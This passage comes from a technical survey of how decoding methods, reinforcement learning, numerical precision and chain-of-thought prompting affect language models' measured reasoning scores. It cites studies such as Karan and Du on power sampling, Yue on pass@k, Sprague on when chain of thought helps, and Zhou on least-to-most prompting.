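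The method chooses among the continuations without knowing the correct answer, by measuring how much more probable the top token is than the second when the model writes its final answer. This gap tended to be larger when the output contained a chain of thought. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) reports that the method raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%. The greedy score was therefore little more than half of what the model could reach with the same parameters and no special prompt. The method takes extra computation, and its measure of confidence is less precise for open-ended answers.

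*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) presents power sampling, a method that aims to draw each complete output $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is its ordinary probability and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. This makes probable outputs more common and improbable ones rarer.

A low temperature also sharpens probabilities, but one token at a time. In a small example adapted from Karan and Du's, a model writes two letters, each *a* or *b*. The output *ab* has probability 0.4, *ba* and *bb* have 0.3 each, and *aa* never occurs. Greedy decoding starts with *b*, which has a total probability of 0.6, and so misses the most probable output. With $\alpha=4$, power sampling starts with *a* 61% of the time. Sampling at the corresponding temperature, 0.25, starts with *b* 84% of the time, because it uses only the total probability of *b*, not how that probability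 is split between two continuations.

Exact power sampling would require adding up the weights of all possible outputs, and there are far too many. Karan and Du use an approximation called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The software generates a block of text, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then replaces the old version $x$ with the new version $x'$ with probability

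$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\},$$

where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of producing $x'$ when rewriting $x$. The software repeats this several times before it adds the next block. It never uses the correct answers. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

Power sampling relies on probable outputs being correct more often, while self-consistency relies on different chains reaching the same answer, so the two methods can give different answers. In the example with the answers 7 and 9, power sampling with $\alpha=4$ returns 7 about 58% of the time because the single most probable chain ends in 7.

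Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and sometimes beat it on programming and science questions. They conclude that base models, trained only to predict text, can reason much better than ordinary sampling suggests. The MATH-500 result needs some caution because one of their three models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete more than half of those problems from memory in Wu's tests. Memorised solutions tend to be highly probable, so power sampling may draw out both memorised solutions and reasoning.

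Later tests found smaller gains. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared base models using different decoding methods with the same models after reinforcement learning. Each output was limited to 8,192 tokens.

| Base model and test | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
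| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling gained only 2 to 4 points over ordinary sampling. It also did not extend the range of problems the smaller Qwen model could solve. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME. The greedy scores on AIME come from single runs on 30 problems, so a three-point lead over another method is a difference of one problem.

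### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. This greatly improves scores on mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or makes it show existing ones more reliably.

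*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning at increasing values of $k$. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when $k$ was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at $k=128$. In another experiment, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

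Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt but lower its score over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model almost always solves both problems at least once, while the trained model solves only the first.

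Yue's team concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. To check for lucky guesses, they read the solutions to GSM8K problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one correct chain of thought. On AIME 2024, this was true of 5 of 6 problems, after the team left out an ambiguous case. The same pattern appeared on programming tasks, where a model is very unlikely to pass all the tests by guessing.

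Wen and colleagues argue that guessing explains more of the result. They defined CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. It uses the pass@k formula, with $c$ replaced by the number of fully correct attempts. A smaller language model judged each chain of thought several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B scored clearly higher on this measure than the base model at every value of $K$ up to 1,024. The improvement was less clear on MATH-500 and another competition set, and there was none on Minerva.

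At such large values of $K$, even rare mistakes by the judge matter, because one wrongly accepted chain can turn a failure into a success. Wen's team limited these mistakes by also requiring all the judgments of a chain to agree, and the lead remained. Yue's hand-checked sample from AIME was too small to show how often the base model guesses. But Wen's objection does not explain the programming results.

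Wen's team also proves that rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning, even though training never checks the reasoning itself. The algorithm in the proof, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If correct chains of thought lead to right answers more often than flawed ones do, the correct chains receive above-average rewards, and training makes them more probable. The proof is consistent with Yue's main claim, because the model must already produce some correct chains for training to reinforce them.

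Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the obstacle that follows from this. For an attempt with reward $r_i$, GRPO uses the training signal

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the signal is zero. With eight attempts per group, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gives no signal in 92% of groups. The model therefore learns least from the problems at the edge of its ability.

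Cai's team first fine-tuned models on a few of a teacher model's solutions to problems that the models had solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. The team then applied reinforcement learning and repeated the process twice. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The procedure seems to extend what models can solve, but the new ability may come from the teacher's solutions. Yue's team had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions raises pass@k at every value of k tested.

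Other experiments are less favourable to Yue's position. Wen's team cites a 2025 study that found significant improvements in pass@k, for k up to 1,024, after reinforcement learning, and another that found new patterns of reasoning after longer training.

Zhang's team tested how much a base model's score improves when some of its tokens come from the trained version. At each step, their program compared the top choices of the base and trained versions of Qwen3 4B. Where the choices differed, at about 4% of positions, it used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. On 120 AIME problems, this raised the average score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its score to 13.2%.

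The base model could evidently write most of a good solution once something steered it at a few points. This supports the view that training largely brings out existing ability, but doesn't prove it, because choosing the token at a difficult point may itself require ability the base model lacks. Only the "Alright" experiment worked without the trained model's help during the solution, and it recovered about a third of the gain.

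The evidence so far suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more probable, although longer training or help from a teacher can add new ones. Whether training has added a capability also depends partly on the inference budget. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 80%, a user with one attempt gains a new capability in practice, but a user with 500 attempts and a reliable way to check them could already solve the problem before training.

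### Sampling and output limits for reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models commonly recommend sampling instead of greedy decoding. According to *DoubtLess* (2026), the recommended settings for Qwen3's reasoning mode are a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-k limits the choice to the 20 most probable tokens. Top-p then keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

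Greedy decoding can get stuck in a loop, which is one reason to sample instead. Repeating a passage often makes another repetition more probable, and if every token in the loop remains the most probable choice, greedy decoding never leaves it. Sampling can leave the loop on any pass. If the chance is 10% per pass, it leaves within 20 passes 88% of the time. Loops have more chances to start in long chains of thought, and a model that repeats itself until it runs out of tokens never gives an answer. Zhang's experiments with power sampling show a similar effect from sharpening. On AIME, 13.1% of outputs ended in repetition with power sampling, compared with 6.7% with ordinary sampling, and 22.4% had no final answer, compared with 12.2%.

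A limit on output length can have the same effect without a loop. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with greedy decoding and changed only the maximum number of tokens. With reasoning mode off, the model scored 51.6% with a 256-token limit, which cut off 59.2% of outputs, and 93.2% with a 1,024-token limit, which cut off 0.2%. In a separate run with reasoning mode on, a 256-token limit cut off every output and the model scored 8.4%. Unless evaluators report the share of unfinished outputs, readers cannot tell whether a low score comes from the limit or from a lack of ability.

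### Why greedy runs differ between machines

Greedy decoding involves no random choice, but the same model and prompt can produce different outputs on different machines because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

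The order depends on the type and number of processors, the software, and how many requests the machine handles together. A request can therefore get a different output when it shares a batch with others than when it runs alone, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The differences in probabilities are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. On another set-up, "know" came first, which changed the text that every later token depended on.

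Yuan's team ran greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across these set-ups, in percentage points. BF16 and FP16 both store numbers in 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer digits. FP32 uses 32 bits.

| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
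| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The first model writes long chains of thought, so small differences have more chances to change a token. Its AIME score has a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or almost three problems out of 30. On MATH-500 in BF16, more than 90% of its outputs differed at some point between set-ups, but most of the effect on accuracy cancelled out over the 500 problems.

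Scores also depend on the program that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models with greedy decoding in six programs, one request at a time on the same type of processor. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored between 61.9% and 78.5% on GSM8K. Ollama produced the lowest score, and the other five programs were within five points of each other. For Qwen3 30B, all six were within 0.1 points. Pape's team traced the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings that change the token probabilities. Evaluators can correct these settings.

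Repeating the test on one machine may not reveal the problem. In most of Pape's tests on GSM8K, all 12 runs with the same program gave the same score. An evaluator who got 61.9% every time might reasonably, but wrongly, take it as a reliable measure of the model. Many papers also give readers too little information to notice the problem. In Pape's literature survey, cited by Verma, only about 36% of papers that ran models locally and released no code named the program they used.

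In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the answers to up to 9.8% of GSM8K questions switched between right and wrong when the same prompt was rerun under a different server load, although the overall score varied only from 61.0% to 64.3%.

Yuan's team recommends sampling several times and reporting the average score, average length and uncertainty. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME in BF16, the standard deviation between set-ups was 1.7 points when each score averaged 16 samples per problem and 0.4 points with 64. Evaluators who need a single greedy run can use FP32, but this doubles the memory and time compared with BF16. The team's alternative, which stores the parameters in 16 bits and calculates in 32, uses about a third less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as consistent.

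## Tasks on which a chain of thought helps, adds nothing or does harm

In Wei's experiments, chain-of-thought prompting tripled the largest PaLM model's score on grade-school mathematics but added less than two points on questions about everyday knowledge. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether other researchers had found the same difference, then tested for it themselves on models from 2023 and 2024.

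### Gains by type of task

Sprague's team searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering on the same model and dataset. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons. If a paper tried several prompts, the team used the best result for each method. It left out methods that run the model several times, such as self-consistency, and methods that use outside tools.

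A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph. The average gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across these three groups, the average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9 out of 100. Across the other groups, which include reading comprehension, translation and text classification, it rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

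Some exceptions outside the three groups involve similar work. One BIG-Bench Hard task is nominally about navigation but mainly requires the model to count steps. Items in MMLU's moral scenarios section contain two separate questions, so the model has to combine two answers.

Sprague and colleagues ran their own tests on 20 datasets and 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with greedy decoding. They adapted the extraction rule to each dataset and checked that models told to answer directly did so. These are the average scores without exemplars. "Soft reasoning" covers questions about stories and arguments in ordinary language.

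| Type of task | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% |

The contrast is sharper in the results for single models. With a chain of thought, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3% to 86.5%, even though it wrote an average of more than 1,000 characters before its answer. Exemplars changed the size of some gains but rarely changed which tasks benefited.

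The average for mathematics probably understates the benefit, because the team included the science test GPQA in that category. Every model scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA with either prompt, and guessing yields 25%. GPT-4o did about as badly as Llama 2 7B, which suggests a fault in the test. Leaving GPQA out raises the average gain in mathematics from 28 points to 37.

A chain of thought sometimes helps on the other groups of tasks too. Of the team's 182 comparisons on knowledge, soft-reasoning and commonsense datasets, 59 showed a statistically significant gain, even after a strict correction for multiple tests. Nearly half of the 59 were on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Ten of the 14 models also improved on StrategyQA, and six improved on MuSR, a set of problems based on long stories.

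Chain of thought uses more computation than direct answering, so Sprague's team does not count its small average gain on other tasks as a success. They argue that a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by asking each question with several prompts and combining the answers. None of the averages above include that correction. With it, gains of a point or two might disappear, but Llama's gain of 67 points on GSM8K almost certainly would not.

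### Questions with an equals sign

Sprague's team looked for a feature that predicts which MMLU questions benefit from written reasoning. The best predictor was whether the question or the model's output contained an equals sign, which usually indicates an equation. The team reports that such questions accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU.

That figure is near the top of a wide range. The share was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama 2 7B. The median across the 14 models was about 62% on MMLU and 89% on MMLU-Pro, which contains far more questions of this kind.

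Even so, only about a tenth of MMLU questions fall into this group, and they contributed 2.4 points of GPT-4o's total gain of 4.2. That is a gain of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the rest. However, evaluators cannot use the sign to choose a prompt in advance, because it often appears only in the model's written solution.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

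Solving a word problem involves setting up the right calculation and then doing it. To find out which part benefits from written reasoning, Sprague and colleagues had models write a formal plan first. For mathematics, the plan was a Python program. For logic, it was a list of statements in a formal language. The team then compared three ways of getting from the plan to the answer:

- The model read its plan and gave the answer at once.
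- The model worked through its plan step by step in writing.
- A separate program carried out the plan. This was the Python interpreter for mathematics and a theorem prover called Z3 for logic.

The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 70B prompted with exemplars. GSM8K-Hard replaces the numbers in GSM8K with larger ones. ContextHub and FOLIO are sets of logic problems, and the ContextHub column covers the easier deductive problems in that set.

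| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| Chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| Plan, then external program | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |

A plan alone added only about three points, so most of the benefit of a chain of thought came from carrying out the steps. This fits the theory that writing tokens lets a transformer use intermediate results in later steps.

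External programs do calculations more reliably than a chain of thought. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, which gives 40. If Courtney had said 4,872,396, the plan would be the same length, and Python would return 4,060,330. A model doing the division in words has to get every digit right, and any mistake carries over into later steps. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it gets all 20 steps of a 20-step calculation right about 67% of the time.

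The external program did not help everywhere. GSM8K problems use small numbers, and Llama already scored 96.1% on them without the program. On FOLIO, the theorem prover could not run 17% of Llama's plans or 47% of the weaker Mistral 7B's, and the team replaced the missing answers with random guesses. The program removes errors in execution but requires the plan to be valid code.

On GSM8K-Hard, the chain-of-thought score understated by 20 points what Llama could do with a Python interpreter. Part of the higher score is due to the interpreter, so whether that score counts as the model's own capability depends on whether users will have such a tool.

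### Tasks on which written reasoning lowers accuracy

Sprague's categories do not predict every result. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could infer a hidden rule from a few examples. In one task, the model sees several lists before and after a change and has to make the same change to a new list. A short program could do this, so the task is symbolic in Sprague's sense, yet a chain of thought lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 51.4% to 47.6%. It also lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 69.7% to 59.6% on multiple-choice visual puzzles described in words, though GPT-3.5 improved on some of the other tasks. One possible explanation for the losses is that written steps help a model apply a rule it knows more than they help it find one.

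Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) searched for harm more systematically in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, starting with six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate or explain their thinking. They expected a chain of thought to hurt models only where the reason for the human failure also applied to models. They judged that this was true of three tasks, and on those a chain of thought lowered accuracy or slowed learning in nearly every test.

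In the first of the three, the model sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules and decides whether a new string follows them too. GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly and 62.5% with a chain of thought. The team draws its explanation from research on people, in which putting a statistical pattern into words pushes them towards a definite rule that fits the pattern less well than their intuition does. Tree-of-thought, which explores several lines of reasoning, raised GPT-4o's score only to 64.6%.

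The second task was to match a photograph of a face to one of five others. All six models did worse with a chain of thought, though the smallest drop was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 97.8% to 94.8%. The proposed reason is that language is too coarse to describe the differences between faces. When describing a face, people tend to list individual features, but recognition depends more on how the features are arranged.

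The third task shows the mechanism most clearly. The model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess, and it went through the list up to 15 times. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique colour. Earlier guesses and feedback stayed in the prompt, so the model could use the colour to look up the correct label. With direct answering, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to label every vehicle correctly. With a chain of thought, it needed 12.5 and tended to stall at about eight correct labels out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the 80% feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 passes to 6.4.

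On the other three tasks, where Liu's team did not expect the human failure to carry over, the results were mixed:

- When judging whether two statements contradict each other, GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had started higher, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.
- When estimating water levels in tilted cups, no model's score changed significantly.
- When choosing the best of four apartments from long lists of features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest problems. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 43% to 20%, partly because it often failed to give an answer after its reasoning.

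The widely quoted drop of 36.3 points from this work is the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. They differ in more than their reasoning, so GPT-4o's own drop of 31.5 points on the letter strings is better evidence of harm. Liu and colleagues compared 50 of their results with 378 from Sprague's experiments and found significantly more failures, and larger ones. But they chose their tasks to find such failures, so the results do not show how often a chain of thought does harm in general.

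### Telling newer models to think step by step

By 2025, many models wrote out some reasoning without being asked. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested whether an explicit instruction to reason still helped. They gave the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond to five ordinary models and three reasoning models, running every question 25 times under each of three conditions. One prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation, another told it to "think step by step", and the default condition added no instruction or required answer format.

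For ordinary models, the step-by-step instruction generally gave a higher average score than the direct one. The gain was 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4 for GPT-4o-mini, though the last was not statistically significant. Sprague's team had found no gain for Sonnet on the larger GPQA set, which is another reason to distrust those near-chance scores. The step-by-step instruction made little difference compared with the default condition, where many models already wrote some reasoning. Much of its apparent benefit therefore arose because the direct instruction lowered scores by forbidding reasoning steps.

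Meincke's team also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 attempts. By this measure, Sonnet improved by 10.1 points and GPT-4o did not change significantly, but the other three ordinary models got worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro falling by 17.2 points. A chain of thought can help with hard questions but introduce occasional errors on easy ones, and even a small rise in errors has a large effect on this measure. If a model's accuracy on a question drops from 99% to 97%, its chance of getting it right 25 times in a row drops from 78% to 47%.

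The reasoning models gained little from the instruction. The average score rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right every time fell by 13.1 points. The instruction also made responses slower, by 20–80% (10 to 20 seconds) for reasoning models and 35–600% (5 to 15 seconds) for ordinary ones.

A reasoning model can write its usual chain of thought whether the prompt asks for steps or for a direct answer, so the experiment mostly measured the effect of an extra instruction. The small differences therefore do not mean that reasoning is useless to these models. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Adding "think step-by-step" raised one reasoning model's recall of facts by about one point on two tests but lowered accuracy on MATH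 in three models.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Some newer models have a setting that turns their long reasoning on or off, which gives evaluators a cleaner test of its effect than an instruction in the prompt. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows why it matters to compare a model with itself. Researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models and rated them on a conversational quality the study calls warm restraint. None got significantly worse with reasoning on, and three got significantly better, even though reasoning models had seemed to do much worse than separately trained chat models.

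The pattern that Sprague's team found appears to hold for mathematics and logic. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called OptimalThinkingBench, extra reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. On simple factual questions, extra reasoning often brought little or no benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Reasoning can, however, help models recall facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3. The leading models could recall 10–20% of facts only with reasoning. An evaluator who tested these models without reasoning would wrongly conclude that they had never learned those facts.

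Recalling where a band played its first show does not seem to require several steps, but *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two causes of these gains. The extra tokens let the model do more computation regardless of their content, much as filler tokens did for DeepSeek V3. Writing down related facts also makes the right answer easier to retrieve. These results may differ from Sprague's partly because MMLU is multiple choice, and a model may recognise an answer in a list that it could not recall unaided.

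Reasoning may add little on tasks a model already does well. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on the letters of words. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same with and without reasoning on four tasks it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6 27B did worse with reasoning when asked to recognise palindromes. The paper suggests that reasoning made the output format more variable. If so, some of the loss may come from how the model presented its answers.

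Evidence is less settled for questions about what other people believe or know. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more errors on these questions. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that length itself caused some of the errors, although harder questions may also prompt longer reasoning. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning made answers to such questions more robust, but could not determine by how much.

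In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), an education benchmark, the reasoning version of a Qwen3 model did 3.4 points better than the non-reasoning version at comparing how well test questions distinguish between students, but 7.7 points worse at predicting students' most common wrong answer. The two versions are separate models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

Asking an ordinary model for a chain of thought can also give opposite results within one study. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 to predict which research ideas would succeed. On the main test, reasoning before answering lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%. On a second test set, it raised the untuned model's accuracy from 12.8% to 36.3%. Scores this low for choosing between ideas suggest that many answers were unusable, so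 part of either change may come from the output format.

### Testing with and without written steps

An evaluator who uses only direct answering or only a chain of thought can underestimate a model. With direct answering alone, Llama 3.1 8B would seem unable to solve four out of five GSM8K problems. With a chain of thought alone, GPT-4o would seem much worse at recognising letter patterns than it is. The higher of the two scores is the relevant one for a claim about what a model can do, provided the evaluator chooses the method on a separate set of questions.

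Two prompts may still be too few. In one part of MuSR, the model reads a story and decides who should do which job. Sprague's team tested it with no exemplars and with one:

| Model | Direct, no exemplar | Chain of thought, no exemplar | Direct, one exemplar | Chain of thought, one exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.2% | 48.8% | 54.4% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% | 89.2% |
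| Phi-3 Small | 61.6% | 47.2% | 46.4% | 66.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 49.6% | 42.0% | 40.8% | 34.0% |

Without exemplars, a chain of thought seems to lower the scores of all four models. With one exemplar, three of them get their best score using a chain of thought, and Gemini gains 35 points over its best result without an exemplar. The fourth, Qwen 2 7B, does best with the plainest prompt. Sprague's team thinks the last step, turning the facts of the story into an answer, is complicated to describe in an instruction and clearer in an example.

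Evaluators can run the equivalent check on a reasoning model by testing it with reasoning on and off, using the software setting if there is one. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some models keep reasoning even when told to answer directly, so such an instruction is a poor substitute for the setting. The survey also reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls, so evaluators may need to test intermediate reasoning budgets as well as the two extremes.

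## Whether splitting a problem into parts closes the gap

To solve a long problem with a chain of thought, a model has to plan a solution and carry out every step in one output. With decomposition, the model instead solves smaller subproblems one at a time, and either the model or a program combines the results. A higher score may mean that the model already had the ability and needed a better procedure, or that the evaluator supplied the hardest part, the plan.

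### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed a method for problems that are harder than the exemplars. It has two stages, which both rely on exemplars and leave the model's parameters unchanged:

1. **Decomposition.** The model receives exemplars of problems divided into easier ones, followed by the new problem. It returns a list of subproblems, and the original problem goes at the end of the list.
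2. **Solving.** The model receives exemplars of solved subproblems, followed by the first subproblem, and returns a solution. Software adds that solution and the next subproblem to the prompt and calls the model again. The last solution is the final answer.

The software only copies text from one call to the next, so the model has to find the earlier result it needs and build on it.

The letter task from Wei's experiments shows how splitting a problem into parts differs from an ordinary chain of thought. The model has to join the last letters of the words in a list, so *worm, jackson, widow, car* should give "mnwr". With a chain of thought, the model lists the last letters, m, n, w and r, and joins them in a single call.

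With least-to-most prompting, the first call divides the list into growing sublists. Three more calls then solve them:

| List in this call | Earlier result in the prompt | New letters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| worm, jackson | none | m, n | mn |
| worm, jackson, widow | mn | w | mnw |
| worm, jackson, widow, car | mnw | r | mnwr |

A model can find the right letters and still make a mistake when joining many at once. Given *pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn* and a chain-of-thought prompt, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 correctly listed the last letters n, e, s and n, but joined them as "ness" instead of "nesn". In least-to-most prompting, most calls add a single letter to an existing string.

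Zhou's team tested code-davinci-002 on 500 lists of each length. Unless otherwise marked in the table, the prompts had two exemplars, one with two words and one with three. Direct answering scored zero at every length.

| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, eight exemplars | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 79.8% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 56.8% | 83.0% |
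| 10 | 39.8% | 46.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 38.4% | 74.0% |

Eight exemplars closed little of the gap on long lists, although they used more than four times as many tokens as the least-to-most solving prompt. None of their lists had more than three words, so the result doesn't show how well a chain of thought would do with longer lists in the exemplars.

The least-to-most scores are close to what a small, constant error rate would produce. A score of 94.0% after three solving calls corresponds to about 98% accuracy per call, and 74.0% after eleven calls corresponds to about 97%. The same calculation for the two-exemplar chain of thought gives about 94% per join on four-word lists and 90% on twelve-word lists, so its accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would produce.

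A twelve-word list takes twelve calls, so some of the gain might come from extra computation. Self-consistency is a rough comparison because it also makes many calls per question. In Wang and Wei's tests, a vote over 40 chains of thought raised the same model's accuracy on four-word lists by only three points. Extra computation alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gain.

Splitting the task did little for a model that could not do the individual steps. With four exemplars, splitting raised the older code-davinci-001's accuracy from 13.0% to 19.6% on four-word lists, which corresponds to only about 58% per solving call. On twelve-word lists it scored 0.1%.

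### Large gains on commands and small gains on word problems

Zhou's team got its largest gain on SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" (jump once, then look three times) into sequences of actions. The team emphasises the version whose test sequences are longer than those in the benchmark's training data. On that version, code-davinci-002 scored 16.7% with direct answering, 16.2% with a chain of thought and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting.

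The chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts contained the same 14 translated commands, chosen to cover the meaning of the whole command language. The least-to-most method added eight exemplars of how to divide a command. The model therefore did not have to discover any rules. The chain-of-thought score shows that it could not reliably apply the rules to a long command in one output, even though it could translate the pieces almost perfectly.

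The gain on GSM8K was much smaller. For this test, both stages went into one prompt with a single exemplar. In the exemplar, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The solution first lists two questions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together, and then answers them. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same solution without the list of questions.

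| Steps in the reference solution | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| 5 or more | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| All problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |

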